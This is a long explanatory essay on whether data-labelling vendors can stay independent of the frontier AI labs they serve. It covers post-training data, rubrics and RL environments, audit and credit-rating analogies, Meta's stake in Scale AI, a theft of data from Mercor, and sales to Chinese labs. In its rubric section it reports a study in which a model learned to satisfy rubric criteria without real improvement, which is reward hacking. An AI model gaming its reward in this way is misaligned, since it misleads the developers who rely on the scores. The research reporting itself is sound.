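# Can data-labelling firms stay independent of the AI labs they serve?

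## What data-labelling firms sell and how it enters a model

Data-labelling firms sell material that people have made or checked, which AI developers use to train and test their models. The material ranges from worked answers to simulated software in which a model practises office tasks. A few firms, including Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake, make most of the sales. The industry sells mostly to a few developers, chiefly the frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People in the trade also call the sellers data vendors, which is probably the better name because much of what they sell is no longer labels.

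Most of the data these firms sell goes into post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a vast amount of text. The initial training teaches the model to predict what comes next, but leaves it a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model with only the initial training completes the sentence and then adds the kind of metadata found on web pages, while a post-trained model answers George W. Bush in two short sentences. Post-training also determines much of a model's manner and which jobs it can do, so whoever decides what counts as a good answer in the data helps shape the finished model. Following an order from start to finish helps show whether a vendor could ever make that decision.

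### One order, start to finish

Suppose a lab orders data from a labelling firm to improve its model's answers to questions about corporate finance. Labs rarely publish such orders, but published accounts cover each step of the process.

The lab starts by writing a specification of what data it wants and what counts as a good answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. Written instructions aren't always enough. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers sent Scale AI instructions along with about 100 comparisons of their own. They had reason to add examples, because they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on some four-way comparisons.

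Next the vendor finds people. *PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), describes how the firm built a public test of 1,100 legal and financial questions. Scale made the test on its own initiative rather than for a lab, but the steps are much the same. The firm recruited 182 professionals and screened them with résumé checks and a qualification test. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance professionals needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience.

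Each expert wrote a question that a colleague or client might ask, and in about 30% of cases built it up over several turns with a chatbot. The expert then wrote a rubric, a list of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Every criterion had to test one thing, be clearly true or false of an answer, and contain everything a grader would need to know. A second expert edited the work and sent comments back. Software checked the rubric against the house rules, and staff read a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the tasks reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

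When a customer orders labels, it helps the firm check their quality. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used a local data firm whose quality team checked each finished batch first, and the researchers also took part in quality control. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract for preference data, in which batches arrive weekly for about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the lab expects to discard a larger share of those batches. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

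A lab's model changes while contractors are labelling data for it. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected human judgements every week and used them to train successively better versions. Such judgements work best when people compare answers from the lab's current model or a closely related one. A vendor therefore can't stockpile them and sell the same set to every lab, because its contractors need to work with the customer's own model.

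After delivery, the vendor may see very little of how customers use its products. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the trade for the research group Epoch AI. When they asked one founder how customers use the firm's products, the founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer".

### The products and what training does with them

The simplest product is a demonstration, which is a prompt with a good answer written in full. The lab trains the model to reproduce the answer piece by piece, so the writer's choices of content and tone pass into the model quite directly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) puts the demonstration set at about 13,000 prompts.

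Preference data records which of two or more answers a person judged better. The lab uses it to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. If answers A and B get scores r_A and r_B, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that the labeller will pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figure, because only the gap counts. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. Once the reward model predicts such choices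 reasonably well, the lab uses it to score new answers from the main model and adjusts the main model towards answers that score high. With this method, the labeller's judgement reaches the main model indirectly, averaged with everyone else's. Those judgements often differ. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. One question in *PRBench* is how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after a market shock without being forced to sell assets. The ratio is the bank's easily sold assets divided by the cash it would lose in a bad month. The table applies four criteria from that question's much longer rubric, with their real weights, to two invented answers.

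| Criterion | Weight in *PRBench* | Changed weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the liquidity ratio correctly | +10 | +10 | met | not met |
| Gives at least three numerical warning triggers | +10 | +10 | met | met |
| Recommends secured borrowing arranged in advance | +7 | +3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to swap assets for better collateral | +7 | +3 | not met | met |

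An answer's score is the sum of the weights it earns divided by the sum of all the positive weights. With the original weights, A earns 20 points out of 34 and scores 0.59, while B earns 24 and scores 0.71. B wins, although it gets the basic definition wrong. If someone decides that the two practical steps are only nice to have and cuts the weight of each from 7 to 3, the same two answers score differently. A now earns 20 out of 26, or 0.77, and B earns 16 out of 26, or 0.62, so A wins.

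In training, the score from the same arithmetic is used as a reward. The model writes several answers to one question, another AI model marks each criterion as met or not, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The first set of weights would push the model towards answers like B, and the second towards answers like A. Rubrics can also give faults negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that gives credit for avoiding faults. When all the weights are positive, this version gives the same result as the sum above.

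A rubric is still a stand-in for quality, and a model can learn to satisfy its criteria without getting better. Mahmoud's team, also at Scale AI, trained a small open model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the marks. When a weak AI model marked the medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong marker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong marker, judges who worked without the rubric preferred the model from before training. Training had made its answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise. This suggests that a rubric's omissions can matter as much as its contents, though the result comes from one experimental setting and a frontier lab may well do better.

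Reinforcement-learning (RL) environments apply the same idea to actions instead of answers. An environment is a simulated workplace or piece of software, and each task in it has an instruction and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a table of revenue by region. The model tries each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model has nothing to learn from, so some buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. Labs can also save the successful runs and train on them as demonstrations.

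Unlike preference data, an environment does not have to be tied to one customer's model. A vendor can design it first and sell it to several labs as off-the-shelf data, or build it to a single lab's specification as custom data. In principle, the vendor decides more of the design when it sells off-the-shelf data.

An evaluation set, like a training set, consists of questions and a means of scoring them, but the developer keeps it out of training and uses it to measure a model. Akyürek and colleagues published their 1,100 tasks and kept another set private so that they could tell whether later models had been trained on the public one. Training is a much bigger business than testing, at least for environments. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for tests by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

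### From image tags to simulated offices

Early machine-learning teams mostly did everything themselves, from collecting data to testing the model. According to *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), this changed because data work was slow and costly. Open datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of tagged photographs, let researchers skip that work, and services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk then let anyone buy labelling by the piece. The typical task, saying what a picture showed, took little training, and two people would usually give the same answer.

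Scale AI was founded in 2016 and grew by doing this kind of work, much of it for self-driving cars. Chatbots changed the task. By 2019 OpenAI was paying Scale's workers to choose the passage of text they liked best from several, a choice with no fixed right answer, and after ChatGPT's success in late 2022 the ratings business spread to every large developer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models began to overtake human writers at about the time of GPT-4, in 2023, and within a year or two could write better answers to ordinary prompts than most people could. Demand moved to harder problems and to people with professional training. Rubrics became a common training tool in late 2024 and 2025, followed by environments, first for coding and then for office work.

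The main vendors have different origins. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020, and in 2025 it had about 110 employees and more than a million contracted labellers. Mercor began as a hiring platform that used AI to interview applicants. Turing matched companies with remote software engineers, and Handshake ran a job network for students and recent graduates, so both already had long lists of skilled people when the labs began to want them. Scale AI labelled data from the start, and Meta, one of the frontier labs, now owns nearly half of it. Many younger companies mainly build environments. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists Mechanize, Fleet and DeepTune among them, and says that such environments imitate products including Slack, Salesforce and Gmail.

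The large vendors now sell environments too. Their advantage over a start-up, one founder told Barber and Denain, is that "they have the guys". They can staff a big project faster than a lab could hire for it.

### What labs do without a vendor

A lab can do a good deal of post-training with no vendor at all, and this limits how much any vendor can influence.

People don't need to rate results that a computer can check. A computer can compare the solution to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run tests on a program. OpenAI trained o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning, on problems of this sort. Someone still has to write the problems, and passing the tests is a crude standard. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests while only some of them are well designed.

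Labs can also use a model to judge answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model decides which of two answers fits them better. The lab then uses these preferences to train a reward model in the usual way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more and of one AI preference at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, it describes human data as noisy but with little systematic bias, and AI data as consistent but possibly systematically biased. AI-written text has largely replaced human-written text for ordinary demonstrations. Labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though they do not publish their mix of human and AI preferences.

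Models write rubrics as well. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a prompt for this, in which the model receives a question and a reference answer and lists essential, important and optional criteria, plus common pitfalls. The resulting rubrics are usable but weaker than an expert's. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites one test in which replacing machine-written criteria with expert ones raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 27%, and another in which a model overrated answers when it scored them against its own rubric. Expert work is slow to gather, however. HealthBench, a medical test set, took 262 physicians.

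Lastly, a lab can hire its own staff to produce data. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" as labs build their own data teams. Working in-house avoids paying the vendor's margin, and in some subjects, especially AI research, the lab's own staff are the experts. It also keeps the lab's training priorities private, whereas a vendor must learn at least some of them to fill an order.

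## Five things independence could mean

A data-labelling firm learns part of a lab's plans and follows the lab's instructions, so it can't be independent in the way a stranger is. People may also mean different things when they call a firm independent. For example, a firm can belong entirely to its founders and still write whatever a lab orders. This section separates five meanings, because evidence about one is often not evidence about another.

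### The definitions

Ownership independence means that no customer owns or controls the vendor. Control doesn't always require a majority of the shares, since a smaller shareholder may have the right to appoint directors or veto certain sales. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, but the size of that stake doesn't by itself show whether Meta controls the company.

Revenue independence means the vendor could lose any one customer and survive. A customer's share of sales is only a rough guide. Suppose a lab provides $40 million of a vendor's $100 million in revenue, and the vendor passes $30 million of the lab's money straight to contractors. If the lab leaves, the vendor stops paying those contractors for the lab's work, so it has to make up $10 million, not $40 million. Whether it can depends on its savings, its fixed costs and how fast it finds other buyers.

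Confidentiality between customers means that what one customer reveals to the vendor does not reach another. A lab reveals its specification, the tasks its model fails at and, when it orders preference data, the model's answers. Some of this can leak without anyone stealing a document. A vendor might notice that one lab's model does poorly on insurance claims, build an off-the-shelf environment for them and offer it to every lab. The other labs would then benefit from what only the first lab had revealed.

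Specification independence means that the vendor, not the customer, decides what counts as a good answer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes framework authority from content authority. Whoever has framework authority sets the rules of an evaluation, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and specification independence requires this authority. Someone with only content authority contributes tasks or data within those rules. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. A vendor's doctors and lawyers may be in much the same position, writing every criterion in a rubric after the lab has decided what the rubric should reward.

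Measurement independence means that a vendor's published evaluations of models don't depend on who pays it. This applies to the choice of tasks and the decision to publish as well as the scores, because a vendor could favour a customer by leaving out subjects in which the customer's model is weak. Independence also depends on access to the models. In twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. A lab that can cut off a vendor's access has some influence over the vendor, even if it pays the vendor nothing.

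### A common test

One test helps with all five. A vendor depends on the lab in a given matter if a change in the lab's wishes would change the vendor's output even though the facts of the task stayed the same.

Suppose a lab had ordered the *PRBench* question about a bank's liquidity ratio, and the vendor cut the weights of the two practical steps because the lab had come to care less about them. Neither banking law nor the bank's position has changed, so only the lab's wish explains the cut, and the vendor has no specification independence on that question. If regulators had redefined the ratio instead, the vendor would have had to rewrite the criterion about its definition whoever the customer was, so the rewrite would not be a sign of dependence. A good argument should be treated like a change in the facts. When a lab points out that a criterion is wrong and the vendor corrects it, the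 vendor is following the evidence.

For a published ranking, the test is whether it would change if a lab started to care much more about its place while its model's answers stayed the same. For confidentiality, the test is what the vendor would tell or sell a lab that grew curious about a rival's orders. Ownership and revenue describe the vendor's position rather than its output, so they help predict the results of these tests. An owner can order a change, and a customer that supplies half the vendor's income can threaten to leave, but a stubborn vendor might resist either.

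A vendor may be independent on some matters and not others. It could follow a lab's wishes about tone and length but refuse to follow them about drug doses. Independence in this sense is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how a vendor would have filled the same order if the lab's wishes had been different. The nearest substitute is to compare cases, such as two vendors with different ties to the same lab.

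### Three invented vendors

Alder has fifty customers. None owns any part of it, and none supplies more than 3% of its revenue. Each customer dictates its own rubric, which Alder's contractors apply, so whenever a customer changes a weight in its rubric, Alder's output changes too. Alder could refuse an instruction, because it could lose any customer this week without much trouble, but it has no particular reason to refuse.

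Birch has a single customer, which owns no part of it. Birch designs every dataset, and the customer either buys it as it is or doesn't buy it. Birch's own experts decide what a good answer is, and they don't change their rubrics when the customer's taste changes. Birch therefore has specification independence, although it would close if the customer left. That independence probably wouldn't last, since Birch's founders have a strong reason to start guessing what the customer would like.

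Cedar is a unit inside a lab, which pays its salaries and could shut it down. It tests many companies' models and publishes the results, and it ranked its owner's model fourth in the latest ones. If Cedar would have published those results however much its owner minded, it has measurement independence without ownership or revenue independence. One unflattering result is weak evidence of measurement independence, because the owner may not have cared about that test.

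| Sense of independence | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | yes | yes | no |
| Revenue | yes | no | no |
| Confidentiality between customers | depends on its safeguards | no second customer | depends on its safeguards |
| Specification | no | yes | unknown |
| Measurement | publishes no results | publishes no results | yes |

### Neutrality, honesty and quality

Alder treats its fifty customers alike, so it is neutral between rivals even though it obeys all of them. Conversely, a vendor that refused to work for one lab it thought careless would be acting on its own judgement, but it would not be neutral.

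A dependent vendor can still be honest. Alder is honest about its dependence if it tells everyone that its customers write the rubrics. Birch could set its own standards and still lie about its experts' qualifications.

Quality is easier to confuse with independence, but research on auditing separates the two. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Discovering a breach takes skill, and reporting it takes independence. An auditor who finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those reports 45% of all breaches, the same share as an auditor who finds half and reports 90% of those. Similarly, a vendor under no pressure can still write a poor rubric. When Mahmoud's team trained a model on rubrics, its answers became less accurate because of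 how the rubrics measured quality, and an independent author could have made the same mistakes.

### Auditors and their other clients

A company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, and investors and lenders rely on the audit. The current international ethics code for accountants, from the standards board IESBA (2025), treats this payment as in itself a threat to independence. The threat might be smaller for an auditor with many clients, for the reason DeAngelo gives.

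*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains how an auditor's expected profits affect its independence. An auditor spends the first year learning a client's business. Because rival firms bid for the work, the winner charges less than that first year costs and expects to recover the loss from later fees that exceed its yearly costs. Those later profits disappear if the client leaves, which gives the client some power over the auditor. But an auditor who goes easy on one client risks losing the others if word gets out, because they have little use for a signature that nobody trusts. The profits from the other clients therefore act as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

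A stripped-down version shows why the number of clients matters. Let Q be the auditor's expected future profits from all clients, and let s be one client's share of them. Suppose that the client will leave unless the auditor approves doubtful accounts. An auditor who refuses keeps (1 − s)Q. An auditor who agrees keeps all of Q unless the truth comes out, which happens with probability p and costs the auditor everything, so the expected profit is (1 − p)Q. Agreeing pays only if

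(1 − p)Q > (1 − s)Q, which means p < s

A firm with two equal clients gains by pleasing one of them if the chance of exposure is below 50%. With fifty equal clients, the threshold falls to 2%.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors learn enough about a client for the early losses and later profits to be large. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the auditor's chance of discovering a breach very vague.

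Reynolds and Francis (2000), in a draft called *Does Size Matter?*, tested the argument in local offices, where it looked weakest. The largest client of each of the five biggest accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales. But local offices did the work, and there the average client made up about 8%. Among 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that mattered more to their local office were more likely to receive a going-concern warning, the auditor's statement of substantial doubt that a company will last another year. Reynolds and Francis's explanation is that a failed audit of a large client does the office more harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, later found that larger offices also produced better audits.

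The 2000 result comes from a single financial year and uses clients' sales in place of fees. Francis held a university chair named after KPMG, one of the five firms, and sent the draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to dispute part of the case for banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. This is some reason not to rely too heavily on the result, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

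The accountants' code limits how far an audit firm can depend on one client's fees, rather than relying on reputation to keep the firm independent. The strictest limits cover public interest entities, such as listed companies and banks. If one of these supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider whether having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it gives its opinion would be an adequate safeguard. If so, it must arrange the review. After five years above the threshold, the firm must step down unless a regulator or professional body agrees that keeping it serves the public interest, for instance because no other firm could do the job. If the firm stays, an outside accountant must review each year's audit. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years, and exceeding it may lead to an outside review but doesn't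 force the firm to step down.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds for investors but get most of their revenue from the companies that issue the bonds. Many also sell consulting to those companies. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) studied India, where a 2010 rule made agencies disclose what each issuer paid them. Many issuers had ratings from several agencies in the same year, so the study could compare an agency that sold consulting to a company with another that rated the same company but sold it no consulting.

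Agencies that sold consulting to a company rated it 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. Their consulting clients also defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade, which suggests the higher ratings did not simply reflect better knowledge of the company. Both gaps grew with the amount paid, and they appeared even though the agencies kept consulting in separate subsidiaries.

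This comes close to the common test, because the company stays the same while its ties to the agency vary. The match is imperfect because companies chose where to buy consulting, and some may have gone to an agency that already rated them generously. The extra defaults still suggest that the higher grades were undeserved.

American regulators allow issuers to pay for ratings within limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a rating agency must disclose and manage the conflict of interest. It may not issue a rating requested by anyone who supplied 10% or more of its net revenue, across all services, in the previous financial year. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2022) argues that regulation can produce inflated ratings even when investors pay. In India, for example, mutual funds may not buy debt rated below BBB-, so a fund that wants a particular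 bond has a reason to want a generous rating.

Neither set of limits covers data vendors, and many vendors could not meet them. A vendor needs at least seven customers to keep each at or below 15% of revenue, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. A vendor that sold only to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would get at least a quarter of its revenue from one of them.

More customers would strengthen some kinds of independence but not others. DeAngelo's argument works because an auditor's other clients have a reason to leave when they learn that it favoured one client. A lab has a similar reason to leave a vendor that passed on its secrets or rigged a ranking against it, but not one that followed another lab's rubric. Fifty customers could therefore make a vendor more careful about confidentiality and measurement while leaving it, like Alder, with no say over its specifications.

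### Does a supplier owe anyone independence?

The comparison with auditors may also assume too much. In *U.S. v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984), the tax authority wanted an auditor's notes on a client's taxes, which a lower court had protected much as it would a lawyer's papers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the analogy because a lawyer is the client's loyal advocate, whereas an auditor is a "public watchdog" who "owes ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders" and to the investing public.

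A data vendor sells a component to a company that will test it, combine it with others and answer for the finished product. The vendor certifies nothing to the public. If a carmaker orders brake pads of a certain hardness, a supplier that ships softer ones because it prefers them has broken the contract. A vendor that replaced a lab's weights with its own would be doing much the same, and the results could be worse than if it had followed the order. A lab that buys from four vendors needs them to work to one standard, or its model will learn from contradictory scores. The public would gain little, because a private firm that few users have heard of would be making choices they could otherwise have blamed on the lab. On this view, a good supplier fails the common test on specification.

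The reply is that some specifications contain judgements about people who are not party to the contract. Suppose a lab orders an environment to train a model to handle refund requests. The automatic scorer could reward the model for paying every refund that the shop's policy allows, or for paying as few as possible. The lab and the vendor might both be content with the second version, but the shop's customers would lose money. Similarly, the weights in a medical rubric help determine whether a model focuses more on reassuring patients or on warning them.

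The strength of this reply depends on the product. It is very weak for image tags and for mathematics problems with known answers, because the facts determine the right answer and the lab's wishes hardly affect it. It is also weak for preferences about length or layout, which affect outsiders too little to matter. It is strong for rubrics and preference data on medicine, law, personal finance and politics, where someone has to decide how much one person's interest counts against another's. It also applies to environments in which the model deals with the public on a company's behalf.

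The objection does not apply to published evaluations, because their readers rely on them much as investors rely on an audit. Writers on AI governance already want evaluators to meet an auditor's standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors free from commercial influence, and the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats it as obvious that an organisation should not provide services to model developers and later audit them. Current practice falls short of this standard. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), AI companies control the terms whether they invite outside evaluators or pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their labs, and tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen.

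Even where the reply is strong, it doesn't show that the vendor should decide what a good answer is. Patients have no more say over a vendor than over a lab. Their interests support a narrower duty, such as refusing certain orders or letting outsiders see the criteria. The brake-pad supplier has a similar duty. It must follow the carmaker's design but may not knowingly ship pads that fail. Likewise, a vendor could accept all of a lab's weights for a medical rubric but refuse to write a criterion that rewards a dangerous dose.

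## Ownership by a rival and the keeping of secrets

Labs mostly want their vendors to keep secrets. A lab that tells a vendor where its model is weak wants to be sure that no competitor finds out. In June 2025, Meta, which competes with other AI labs, bought nearly half of Scale AI, the best-known vendor.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Before June 2025, Scale AI worked for several rival developers at once, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Meta had also been an investor since May 2024, when it and Amazon joined a $1 billion funding round. On June 12, 2025, Meta announced a much larger deal. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported a price of around $15 billion in cash for 49% of the company, while later reports gave $14.3 billion. The lower price valued Scale at about $29 billion.

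Meta's new shares carry no votes, so Meta can't use them to choose Scale's directors, but it had other ties to the company. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta. *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he kept a seat on Scale's board. Directors normally see a company's accounts, plans and largest contracts. Meta also remained a customer, and a spokesperson said the two companies would do more work together on training data.

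Jason Droege, the strategy chief who became Scale's interim chief executive, tried to reassure its other customers that Scale remained committed to working with them. Scale also said it would keep operating as an independent business. Only a few of its roughly 1,500 employees were due to follow Wang.

Several of Scale's biggest customers were not reassured. Four days after the announcement, Nolan, citing Reuters, reported that Google, the largest of them, planned to cut ties and had already talked to Scale's competitors about moving much of the work. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep buying from Scale, because acquisitions were bound to happen and labs that froze one another out would slow innovation. But on June 19, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following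 startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving as well.

In July 2025 Scale laid off staff, blamed overhiring and changes in the market, and said that it was not profitable. After the cuts it had about 1,200 employees. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave its 2024 revenue as $870 million, but that figure predates the deal and so doesn't show what the departures cost. SiliconANGLE also reported that Surge AI, which already took in more than $1 billion a year, had benefited from Scale's tie to Meta. Scale stayed in business, and Meta still owns 49% of it. Scale also works for the US Department of Defense and other public bodies, which don't compete with Meta. In March 2026 it expanded its research arm under the name Scale Labs, and in July 2026 it appointed a new chief executive, Francis deSouza.

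### Ownership or quality?

Customers could have left because a rival owned almost half of Scale, or because Scale's data no longer suited them. The second explanation looks better for OpenAI. Its spokesperson told Metz that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta's deal. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that Scale lacked the expertise it needed for reasoning models and agents, and had turned to newer vendors, including Mercor. OpenAI may have its own reasons for describing events this way, but Nolan had already mentioned the earlier pullback while Friar was still saying that OpenAI would stay.

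Google's timing suggests that Scale's ownership mattered more than the quality of its data. Google was talking to other vendors within days of Meta's purchase, which a slow loss of confidence in the data would not explain. Still, every large lab wanted more expert data by then, so Google may have had the same complaint as OpenAI, and the purchase may only have been its final reason to leave. The reports of Google's plans also came from unnamed sources. Surge's gains fit both explanations, because it had no outside investors and a reputation for expert work.

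The reports from June 2025 describe a fear that Meta might see its rivals' plans. Metz, Nolan and Axios don't report that it did. Meta also had a reason to leave the secrets alone, since it would bear nearly half of any fall in Scale's value. Let G be what a rival's plans are worth to Meta, p the chance that Scale's other customers find out, and L the value that Scale loses if they leave. Leaving aside lawsuits and conscience, taking the secret pays only if

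G > 0.49 × p × L

With invented figures of $500 million for G, 50% for p and $4 billion for L, Meta's expected loss is $980 million, so taking the secret isn't worthwhile. But once several big customers have left, Scale has less to lose. If L falls to $1 billion, the expected loss is only $245 million, and taking the secret becomes worthwhile. Each departure therefore makes the remaining customers a little less safe. This gives them a reason to leave early, just as depositors at a shaky bank do even if they think the bank is probably sound.

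### What a vendor learns from its orders

Vendors learn about a lab's plans through their ordinary work. An order for 500 tasks about insurance claims suggests that the lab is planning a product for insurers. The weights in a rubric show which behaviour the lab wants most. Preference data contains answers from the lab's current model, which may not be public for months.

A vendor learns more about a lab's model from repeat orders than from a single one. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes the usual cycle, in which a lab runs experiments, finds what its model still can't do, and returns to the vendor for data to fill the gap. A vendor that keeps a list of these requests has a fairly good record of the model's weaknesses and when the lab noticed them.

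A vendor can sometimes estimate how weak a lab's unreleased model is at a task. If the lab returns an RL task because the model failed all 64 attempts, the model's success rate on that task is probably below 5%. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 only about 4% of the time (0.95^64 ≈ 0.04). With a hundred such rejections across accounting, law and medicine, the vendor could tell a competitor where the lab is behind.

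A lab can spread its orders over several vendors so that none of them sees everything. Friar said OpenAI works with many. But more companies then hold some of the lab's secrets, and rivals often can't avoid sharing vendors. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. If two labs each use three of those four, they have at least two in common. Each of these vendors employs tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom might reveal a lab's secrets.

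### The theft at Mercor

A vendor can also lose secrets to hackers. On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the hackers allegedly took candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets. The data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, with no promise of exclusivity. That price is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, which is more than $1.5 million.

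The harm to the labs depends on what was in the files, which Kannegieter notes outsiders didn't know. Personal details mainly put the contractors at risk, and class-action lawsuits soon followed. Finished training data would let a competitor skip the expense of making it. Specifications and rubrics would probably harm a lab more, because they would show how it trains its models and what it plans to train next.

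Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, reportedly over this last concern, and doesn't seem to have resumed it. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), citing Wired, reported on July 22 that the suspension was still in force. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, still listed the suspension in early November and didn't mention a resumption. Meta could have restarted some work quietly, since labs seldom announce such contracts.

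Mercor could afford the loss. In July it said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue despite the theft, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still among its main customers that month.

Scale lost several large customers without any known leak, while hackers robbed Mercor and the only large customer publicly known to have suspended work was Meta. One explanation for the difference is that a vendor can repair its security after a theft, whereas a rival's stake is a lasting reason for suspicion. Another is that the labs had fewer places to go, since some had already left Scale by 2026. Dagher argues that customers lose a lot by leaving an experienced vendor because few firms can keep up quality on big projects. Two cases can't show which explanation matters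 more, but they suggest that the threat of losing customers, which is supposed to make a vendor careful, is weaker when customers have few good alternatives.

### Sales to Chinese labs

A vendor can also help a lab's competitors openly, by selling to them. On August 5, 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs spend roughly $500 million a year on American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the estimate came from two entrepreneurs, who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for RL environments.

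Split evenly, $500 million is about $83 million per lab, which is small compared with American spending. Each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, according to *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that AfterQuery, a younger vendor, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. At Mercor's reported pace of $2 billion a year, 2% would be about $40 million. Together the two firms would account for less than a fifth of Forbes's estimate, so other vendors would have to account for more than $400 million for the estimate to be right.

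That may be possible, because many vendors seem to be involved. On November 11 ChinaTalk, which published Kannegieter's article, linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs, among them Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery. EconoTimes stresses that the evidence and the type of work varied, and that the list doesn't show that all nine sold environments. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

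Some requests were more sensitive than office work. Tencent had prepared a shopping list covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to Roko's Basilisk. But ChinaTalk did not establish that any vendor had sold environments for cybersecurity or biology. It also cautioned that training on ordinary coding work doesn't necessarily make a model good at hacking.

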